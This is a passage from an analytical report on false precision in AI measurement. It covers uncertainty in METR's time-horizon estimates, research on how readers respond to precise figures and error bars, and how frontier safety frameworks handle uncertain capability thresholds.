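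Five days after METR published the first estimate, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". It also described AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months, although the doubling is in task length. In April, an online summary titled *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) listed "~12 hours" for Opus 4.6 among its key points, with no interval. The next point projected that AI would handle month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

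Ratios of horizons can look even more exact. The newsletter Understanding AI compared GPT-2's two seconds with about three hours for GPT-5 and concluded that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder". METR's figure for GPT-5 is about 2 hours 17 minutes, which gives a ratio of about 4,100.

METR's staff were more cautious about the estimates. Cotra wrote on 5 March that she didn't take "the specific number literally", because the suite had few very long tasks and many of the figures for how long those tasks take people were guesses. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 had been above 16 hours since February.

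METR also warns against reading a horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people who attempt them have no previous knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the code might need much less time. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

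Even so, Cotra changed her forecast because of the Opus 4.6 result. In January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours, partly because of a simpler result that doesn't depend on the curve. Of the 19 tasks in the suite that METR thought would take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. That was good evidence that 24 hours was too low, but weak evidence for any particular higher number.

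### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap leaves out errors in the human times, and these errors are large. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. For a task that four people completed, averaging their times would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

These errors probably inflate the estimated horizons of the strongest models. When measurements are noisy, the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that takes 12 hours.

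*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, included uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans in the horizon estimates, which made their intervals 14% wider. The increase was small because random errors in the times for individual tasks partly cancel out over a large suite, and because the intervals were already very wide.

A systematic error is more serious because it doesn't average out across tasks. If the people METR hired were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, every human time would be wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

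METR's average also leaves out failed attempts. When someone gives up after ten hours, that suggests the task is long, but only the faster people who finished it count towards its recorded time. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, roughly enough to cancel Barry's central correction for random error. Together, the two analyses suggest that the 12-hour estimate isn't clearly too high or too low, but they give no reason to trust it to within an hour or two.

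### Why the trend is more certain than its points

In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. To estimate it, an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

where *d* is a model's release date in months and the doubling time is 1/*b*. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is also twice as long. This raises *a* by 1 but leaves *b* unchanged, so the doubling time stays the same.

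Independent errors in the models' estimated horizons also matter less for the slope, because an error of a few hours in one horizon is small on a chart that runs from seconds to hours. Suppose 25 models come out at regular intervals over six years, and their horizons double every seven months. If each horizon has a standard error of one doubling, its 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, but the 95% interval for the doubling time is only 6.2 to 8.0 months.

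The slope is less reliable if errors grow with task length. Suppose the newest horizons are 30% lower than estimated because of noise in the human times, as Barry thinks possible, but the oldest are unaffected. Correcting the error would remove about half a doubling from the measured growth. Over six years, this would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 7.4, and over a single year of rapid progress, from 3.6 months to 4.3. A claim that progress has recently accelerated is therefore less certain than the long-run trend.

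ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

The shape of the trend is also in dispute. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that the data can't show which growth curve is right. Curves that nearly match over past dates may still give very different forecasts.

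The doubling time also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People often fail long tasks too, so a model can be more reliable than they are and still fail most of the time.

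The 80% horizon is the least certain of METR's published figures. Moss thinks it is about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's alternative curves mostly raise it, in some cases doubling it.

### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, every tenfold increase in the horizon covers the same distance. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test whether these increases represent similar gains in ability.

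METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and fitted its shape to the data. Their fuller version uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. This version allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family to resemble each other.

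It also accounts for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, a model would be expected to pass all or fail all of them in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so extra attempts add less information than METR assumes when fitting its curve.

Task difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute tasks, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder.

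Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fitting. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The gains came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same estimates, so the paper mainly corrects the horizons of GPT-4-era models and offers little evidence about the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

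They don't challenge the exponential growth in horizons, but they warn that the rise in difficulty with task length may flatten or steepen again beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If it flattened between one day and one week, for example, a small gain in ability could greatly increase horizons.

### METR's case for publishing

METR states that it publishes an estimate once a model is public and it has a figure "that we can stand behind". Its work suggests why even an estimate as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6 might qualify. METR published the interval with the estimate, and most of Barry's alternative analyses produced estimates inside it. Each estimate also adds to a trend supported by several years of data. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) complained that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours. One commenter conceded that individual measurements were very noisy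 but defended the exponential trend because several years of data supported it.

METR also wants readers to be able to understand its method, and gives this as one reason for not using splines, though it accepts that some kind of spline would be better. The simple curve makes the estimates worse for models with horizons of a few minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found, but makes little difference for recent models.

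This is a good defence of publishing the chart with its intervals, but a weaker one of highlighting a central figure for a model that has nearly exhausted the tasks. The February data could support little more than "probably more than 5 hours, with no reliable upper limit". METR came close to saying this in its later notice about measurements above 16 hours.

### The November 2026 update

Better estimates for strong models require longer tasks. According to METR's announcement of *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the update raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals. But Opus 4.6 came close to saturating the new suite within weeks.

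METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The revision adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the original pace. "About a working week" is suitably rough, but readers still need the interval. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it.

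If a working week is 40 hours, the new figure is closer to Cotra's January forecast than to the 100 hours she expected after seeing the Opus 4.6 result. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and the year isn't over.

Some of the coverage misreported the trend. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) state that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper reported a doubling every seven months, so readers of these articles would think progress had hardly accelerated.

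METR now finds it hardest to measure work that a program cannot check. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, explains that developers can easily train models on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but that it is harder to train them on choices such as which research direction to pursue. A time horizon based mainly on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while models improved more slowly at work that a program cannot check.

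Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares 80% horizons on the companies' own work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

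Naam's comparison relies on METR's 80% horizons and on a conversion from a general index of AI ability, both of which are uncertain. But even if the 80% horizons are ten times too high, as Moss argues, the extrapolated figure would still be 13 times OpenAI's. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the difference between self-contained test tasks and everyday research. A confidence interval for METR's tasks doesn't account for that difference.

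## How precise numbers affect the people who read them

The case against false precision is partly a claim about readers. It has four steps:

1. People state safety figures more exactly than the measurements allow.
2. Readers take the exactness as a sign of reliability.
3. This changes what they decide.
4. Their decisions are worse as a result.

There is strong evidence that safety figures are too exact, since most safety benchmarks rely on pass/fail proportions, typically with no range of error. Whether this misleads decision makers depends on how they respond to the extra digits. Reporting 292 harmless replies out of 300 as "97.3%" would be careless, but it would do no harm if readers ignored the extra digits.

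### Digits as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer published the best-known experiments on how people respond to precise numbers in 2014. In the first, 187 volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to factual questions. They thought that people who gave precise answers, such as 2,611 miles, were more confident than people who gave round ones, such as 2,600 miles. In the second, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with the help of suggestions from an audience. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, when they chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred audience members who had given more precise estimates, such as $63 instead of $60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could use false precision to look like an expert.

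These were small experiments with low stakes, and the participants knew little about the advisers except the numbers they gave. A regulator who reads a system card knows who wrote it and can look up how the developer ran the test, so the precision of the numbers may influence the regulator less.

Readers are also partly right to take digits as a sign of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information missing from their own confidence ratings. Someone who says "2,611 miles" has probably looked it up. But financial analysts whose forecasts have more digits than usual are less accurate on average, even after researchers round off the extra digits. The digits in a safety score usually have nothing to do with anyone's confidence, since dividing 292 by 300 gives 97.3% regardless of the test's quality.

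Some readers distrust figures that look too exact. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a "congruence principle" that the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of what it describes. A person who gives a single figure for something nobody can calculate will seem less credible. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that less reflective people took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed highly certain. That research varied how confident the forecasters were, not how precise their numbers were. If precision has the same effect, false precision is more dangerous for people who skim headlines than for people who study the test.

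### From impressions to decisions

Research on negotiation comes closer to real decisions. An anchor is a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. In 2008, Janiszewski and Uy found that people's estimates stay closer to an exact anchor, such as a price of $4,988, than to a round one, such as $5,000. In records of 12,581 home sales in Florida, houses with exact list prices, such as $284,700, also sold closer to their list prices than houses with round ones did. Sellers who choose exact prices may know the market better, so the sales records alone don't prove that the exact prices caused this. In 2013, Mason and colleagues found that exact opening offers also led to counteroffers closer to the opening offer than round ones did.

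Loschelder and colleagues found in 2016 that extra precision generally strengthened an anchor for amateurs, but for experts only up to a point. A property expert who receives an offer of $978,781.63 may conclude that the buyer is bluffing. This reaction was weaker when the buyer gave a reason for the figure. By analogy, "97.3% safe" would sway a journalist or a customer more than a professional evaluator. A plausible account of the method might reassure the evaluator even if the method was poor.

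Few experiments have tested officials. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser report survey experiments with national security professionals. Professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, although critics had warned that such numbers would bias decision makers. However, when professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor estimators. In AI safety, the specialists who supply risk estimates may therefore need more protection from false precision than the officials who read them.

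The professionals' caution is evidence about numbers in general, but it doesn't show how officials would react to "97.3%" instead of "about 97%", or to a single figure instead of a range. None of these experiments used AI safety scores or tested people who approve AI models. The claim that false precision leads to worse decisions about AI therefore rests mostly on reasoning. For example, a regulator with a limit of 5% might clear a model with a failure rate of "2.7%", but ask for more tests after learning that the interval extends to 5.2%. News reports on METR's time horizons show that intervals get left out before results reach the public, but not that anyone made a worse decision as a result.

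### Misread error bars

Readers can also misunderstand a figure that comes with an error bar. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, finds that when AI developers draw error bars at all, the bars nearly always extend one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but Arawjo says people think it almost certainly does.

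The choice of bar matters a lot when comparing the "97.3% safe" model with its rival, which failed 16 of the same 300 prompts.

| Error bar | First model | Rival | Do the bars overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side | 96.4% to 98.3% | 93.4% to 96.0% | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 95.5% to 99.2% | 92.1% to 97.2% | Yes |

If the two results were independent, two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, but the shorter bars make the first model look clearly safer.

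The longer bars can mislead in the other direction, because overlapping bars don't prove that two models are equally safe. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error. The standard error of the gap between them is then √2 times as large. If the bars just touch, the size of the gap in standard errors is

$$\frac{2\times1.96}{\sqrt2}=2.77 \text{ for 95\% intervals,} \qquad \frac{2\times1}{\sqrt2}=1.41 \text{ for one-standard-error bars}$$

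Chance would produce a gap of at least 2.77 standard errors about 0.6% of the time, and a gap of at least 1.41 about 16% of the time. Two charts that look identical can therefore differ in how strong their evidence is, depending on what the error bars mean. Many charts are published without this information. Arawjo notes that Scale AI, which runs model leaderboards, reports its averages plus or minus an unlabelled amount. Anthropic has described bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without stating whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals. He found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, METR's, and its bars were almost too faint to see.

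Arawjo also discusses a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher, who found two problems with error bars on bar charts. Readers think that values inside the coloured bar are more likely than values beyond its end. They also tend to treat values inside the error bar as possible and values outside it as impossible. The first bias would make a chart of failure rates look too reassuring, because the higher rates lie outside the coloured bar. It would make a chart of the share of harmless replies look too worrying. Correll and Gleicher found that people drew more accurate conclusions from charts in which the colour fades beyond the 95% interval.

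### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers might leave out an error range because they expect readers to trust an uncertain figure less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. In the unemployment text, one group read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. A second group also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

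The table combines the four experiments and shows, in standard deviations, how much each group's average rating differed from that of people who read nothing about uncertainty. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Form of uncertainty | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
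| Verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust very little, while the verbal statement reduced it considerably more. Some loss of trust in the figure is appropriate, because readers should rely less on an uncertain number. Loss of trust in the source is a bigger problem for a developer, who would be trusted less for being honest.

The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some saw a rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

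Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and stating the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the source.

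The loss of trust may be small partly because many readers hardly notice the range. In the UK study, people who read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081, rated the figure no more uncertain than did people who saw 591 alone. In one of the earlier experiments, the width of the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed, even though the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest. Words such as "estimated" and "around" also went largely unnoticed. A developer could probably add "94.8% to 98.6%" to its safety score without losing much trust, but readers may not understand the score any better.

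Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that in various studies between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which giving a range for future deaths reduced trust in scientists.

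Specific caveats may preserve trust better than a general statement that a figure is uncertain. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research. The students rated scientists as more trustworthy, and no less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own work. If so, a developer should lose less trust by saying "we tested only direct requests" than by saying "there is some uncertainty about this score".

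Ratings of trust don't show whether people will act on a figure. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies, mostly about sport, with 17,615 participants, who earned more money for accurate predictions. Participants made a prediction and then saw advice, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Half the participants also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's.

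People chose the adviser's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The effect went in the same direction in all but one of the studies, although it was not always statistically significant. It didn't depend on the width of the interval or on the quality of the advice, which was sometimes random. Intervals therefore don't seem to discourage people from taking advice, but they can make bad advice slightly more persuasive. If a grader misses half of all failures, an interval that ignores those mistakes might make its safety score seem more credible.

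### The case for exact numbers

People who worry about false precision often prefer round numbers or words, but both can lose information. US intelligence analysts have long used phrases such as "likely" to avoid suggesting more rigour than they intend. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this caution loses information. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded the forecasters' percentages into two, three or seven categories, to match common sets of phrases, and compared the rounded forecasts with what happened.

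Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made forecasts less accurate. The result held for a broad range of forecasters and didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular way of scoring accuracy. They compared each forecast with a rounded version of itself, so the result isn't affected by the possibility that worse forecasters round more. That is a common problem with evidence on rounding. Clements (2021) notes it in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, where he found that rounded probabilities of economic decline were less accurate.

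The mathematics shows why rounding hurts a good forecaster, and how much. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *r*, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the error added by stating *r* instead of *p*. Suppose a perfect forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each is rounded to the middle of one of *k* equal categories. Rounding then increases the average error by a fraction 1/(2*k*²), which is 12.5% for two categories, 5.6% for three and 1% for seven. The actual increase depends on the forecaster's skill and the questions, but the calculation suggests that "likely or unlikely" loses far more accuracy than a seven-step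 scale does.

The same reasoning only weakly supports reporting "97.3%". A forecaster may have a reason for choosing 37% over 40%, but the last digit of a safety score comes from a division. Rounding the score to the nearest whole point increases its typical error from 0.93 points to about 0.97, while rounding to the nearest five points would increase it to 1.7. A whole number is therefore precise enough for this test, but much coarser rounding would lose information.

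Rounding can also fail to communicate uncertainty, because readers who see only "0.4" can't tell whether the writer was unsure or just preferred round numbers. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends keeping the best estimate and stating how firm it is, for example "0.37, with a standard error of about 0.1".

Vague words have caused more serious trouble. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy mentioned only "a fair chance of success", by which its author meant "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable, and authorised the invasion. The Joint Chiefs' round estimate would have been clearer, even without decimals.

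Vague words are also harder to check. If an analyst gives many events a 30% chance, anyone can later count whether about 30% of them happened. Nobody can do this for "a fair chance" without first deciding what it means. Organisations may welcome the vagueness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down potential dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer that replaced all its safety scores with words such as "robust" would avoid false precision, but it would be much harder to hold to account.

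### Uncertainty as an excuse for delay

Another objection is that if developers attach wide intervals to every safety figure, opponents of regulation can argue that the evidence is too weak to act on. Casper and colleagues describe similar arguments in earlier debates. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues caution that people who call for evidence-based AI policy don't always agree with each other.

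Casper and colleagues stress how much remains unknown about AI, and they don't recommend hiding that uncertainty. They separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence may be a good reason to delay a ban on a type of model, but it is a reason to hurry with requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents, since these produce the missing evidence and are less of a burden than a ban. A developer could object that even these requirements are a burden, or that they will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do much of this, and that any stricter rules would be based on what people learned.

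A numerical range is also harder to use as an excuse for delay than a general statement of uncertainty, because it includes the bad possibilities. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. For those nine alone, the calculation behind the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 28%. Someone who would carry on after hearing "we have had no failures" might stop and check after hearing that the failure rate could be as high as 28%. An exact safety score with no range can also cause delay if it persuades a regulator that there is nothing to investigate.

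### Numbers that stand for judgements

Some of the most prominent numbers in AI safety, such as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, are judgements rather than test results. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor, who call such estimates meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". In their view, even a rough percentage would be falsely precise, and policymakers should not act on it.

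The evidence from Friedman and colleagues partly addresses this. Many of their questions also lacked a standard method of calculation, yet the forecasters' percentages contained useful detail. But the researchers could show this only because they had 380 questions with known answers. A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to check. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 10%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the odds shift towards the first expert by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If one does happen, the result comes too late to help anyone prevent it.

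A rough number can still be useful. A scale with seven equal categories would put both 0.1% and 10% in its lowest one, although the second risk is a hundred times as large. If a precaution would remove the risk and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe, it would be worth taking at 10% but not at 0.1%. The difference between 10% and 12% would not affect this decision, and no track record shows that experts can tell the two apart. Knowing how firm the 10% is would be more useful, since one expert might drop to 2% after reading a good counterargument and another might hardly move.

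Quantitative risk models break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose experts estimate the chances of five steps on the way to a biological attack as 30%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 45%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.27%. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of

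$$2^{\sqrt5}\approx4.7$$

The range is then about 0.06% to 1.3%. If the same experts were too optimistic about every step by a factor of 2, the true probability would be 8.6%. The second digit of "0.27%" therefore carries no information, and the first carries very little. The model is still helpful because critics can see which step they disagree with.

Another problem with ratings is that someone has to decide how much each part counts. Casper and colleagues rated six countries and the European Union on 15 regulatory goals, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they gave the EU nine ticks, five marks for partial progress and one cross, but didn't calculate a total. The EU would score 76.7% if a partial mark counted as half a tick, and 68.3% if it counted as a quarter. No measurement can settle which weight is right, but readers can check whether the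 EU requires developers to report incidents.

Safety ratings of AI companies, such as the Future of Life Institute's, combine reviewers' judgements into grades. Suppose six reviewers give a company an average of 2.30 on the American grade scale, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 1.7 to 2.9, or from a C− to almost a B. This interval reflects only disagreement between reviewers, not uncertainty about the choice of criteria or about whether the company's policies make its models safer. If the same reviewers grade a second company, comparing each reviewer's two scores may give a more precise estimate of the gap between the companies than of either company's grade.

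Replacing 2.30 with "C+" still implies more precision than six reviewers can justify, because neighbouring letter grades are only 0.3 or 0.4 points apart. Letters also create artificial gaps. If the boundary between C+ and B− is 2.5, companies averaging 2.49 and 2.51 get different grades, while companies averaging 2.20 and 2.49 may get the same one.

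## How current safety frameworks handle uncertain measurements

A safety framework sets out which model abilities require a developer to strengthen its safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025). In the EU, companies can also sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act.

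None of the four frameworks sets a limit such as "fails on no more than 5% of harmful prompts". People would use a result like 8 failures in 300 only as evidence when making a judgement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | An ability described in the policy, such as significant help with making biological weapons | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level", for example in cyber attacks or AI research | A risk above the level that the company has defined as acceptable |
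| Number or description | Description, plus a doubling of pace for AI research | Description, plus a fivefold speed-up as one sign of Critical self-improvement | Description, with test results as early warnings | Measurable tiers that each company writes for itself |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
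| What the company must disclose about uncertainty | Its evidence and reasoning, with no set error range | Its tests, results and reasoning, with no set error range | No set error range | How its safety margin allows for uncertainty |
| What happens if the result is unclear | No fixed rule, but Anthropic has added safeguards as a precaution | The safety group can ask for deeper tests, and OpenAI has also added safeguards as a precaution | An early warning starts a response plan before the model reaches the level | The company has to count the uncertainty against the model |

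### Thresholds in words

A threshold stated in words can't be falsely precise, but two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help a model gives is "significant". Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

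OpenAI and Google DeepMind use test scores to trigger closer study of a model. OpenAI chooses scores on automated tests, called indicators, that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold", a result indicating that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An error of a few points should do less damage under this approach than it would if the score alone determined whether the model had reached the threshold or critical level.

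The automation of AI research is the main exception, because two of the companies give a number for it. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to a substantial speed-up from historical rates but gives no figure. A company progressing at 2.5 times its old pace would exceed Anthropic's doubling but reach only half of OpenAI's fivefold pace. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, for models that help researchers a great deal.

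Anthropic had to explain what doubling means. Its policy defines it as two years of ordinary progress in one year, and illustrates this with "effective" computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. If ordinary progress multiplies effective computing power by *S* in a year, progress at *r* times that pace multiplies it by

$$S^{\,r}$$

In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each grow threefold, so *S* is 9. Doubling the pace gives 9² = 81 rather than 18, and 1.9 times the original pace would give about 65.

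Anthropic clarified the threshold's wording in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026, version history). The two readings would have led to opposite conclusions about Mythos Preview, which reportedly sped up staff about fourfold but overall progress less than twofold.

### What companies must say about uncertainty

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include test results, an assessment of each threat and a discussion of whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It doesn't have to include a confidence interval or a statement of how confident the company is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision.

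The EU Code has the most demanding rules on measurement, requiring model tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is sound within the test itself, so a test lacks it if the grader misses half of all harmful replies. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A test that uses only blunt requests lacks it if attackers disguise theirs. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results with the same data, code and settings.

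Companies that have signed the Code must also add a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that attackers get around. Most of these are systematic errors, which are the more serious part of the problem and which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out.

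The Code doesn't fix the size of the safety margin, and companies may express a risk in words instead of numbers. Two companies with identical results could therefore choose different margins and reach different decisions, and both could reasonably argue that they had followed the Code. A fixed margin would be easier to enforce, but nobody has enough data to say what it should be for a risk such as a biological attack.

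### When the tests don't settle it

Anthropic has the longest public record of dealing with unclear results. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each to a level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Keeping that commitment depended heavily on knowing when a model was about to reach it.

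Anthropic's early policy left room for error with a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, so that a model would not outgrow its safeguards between tests. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead, even though the policy gave the buffer as a precise figure.

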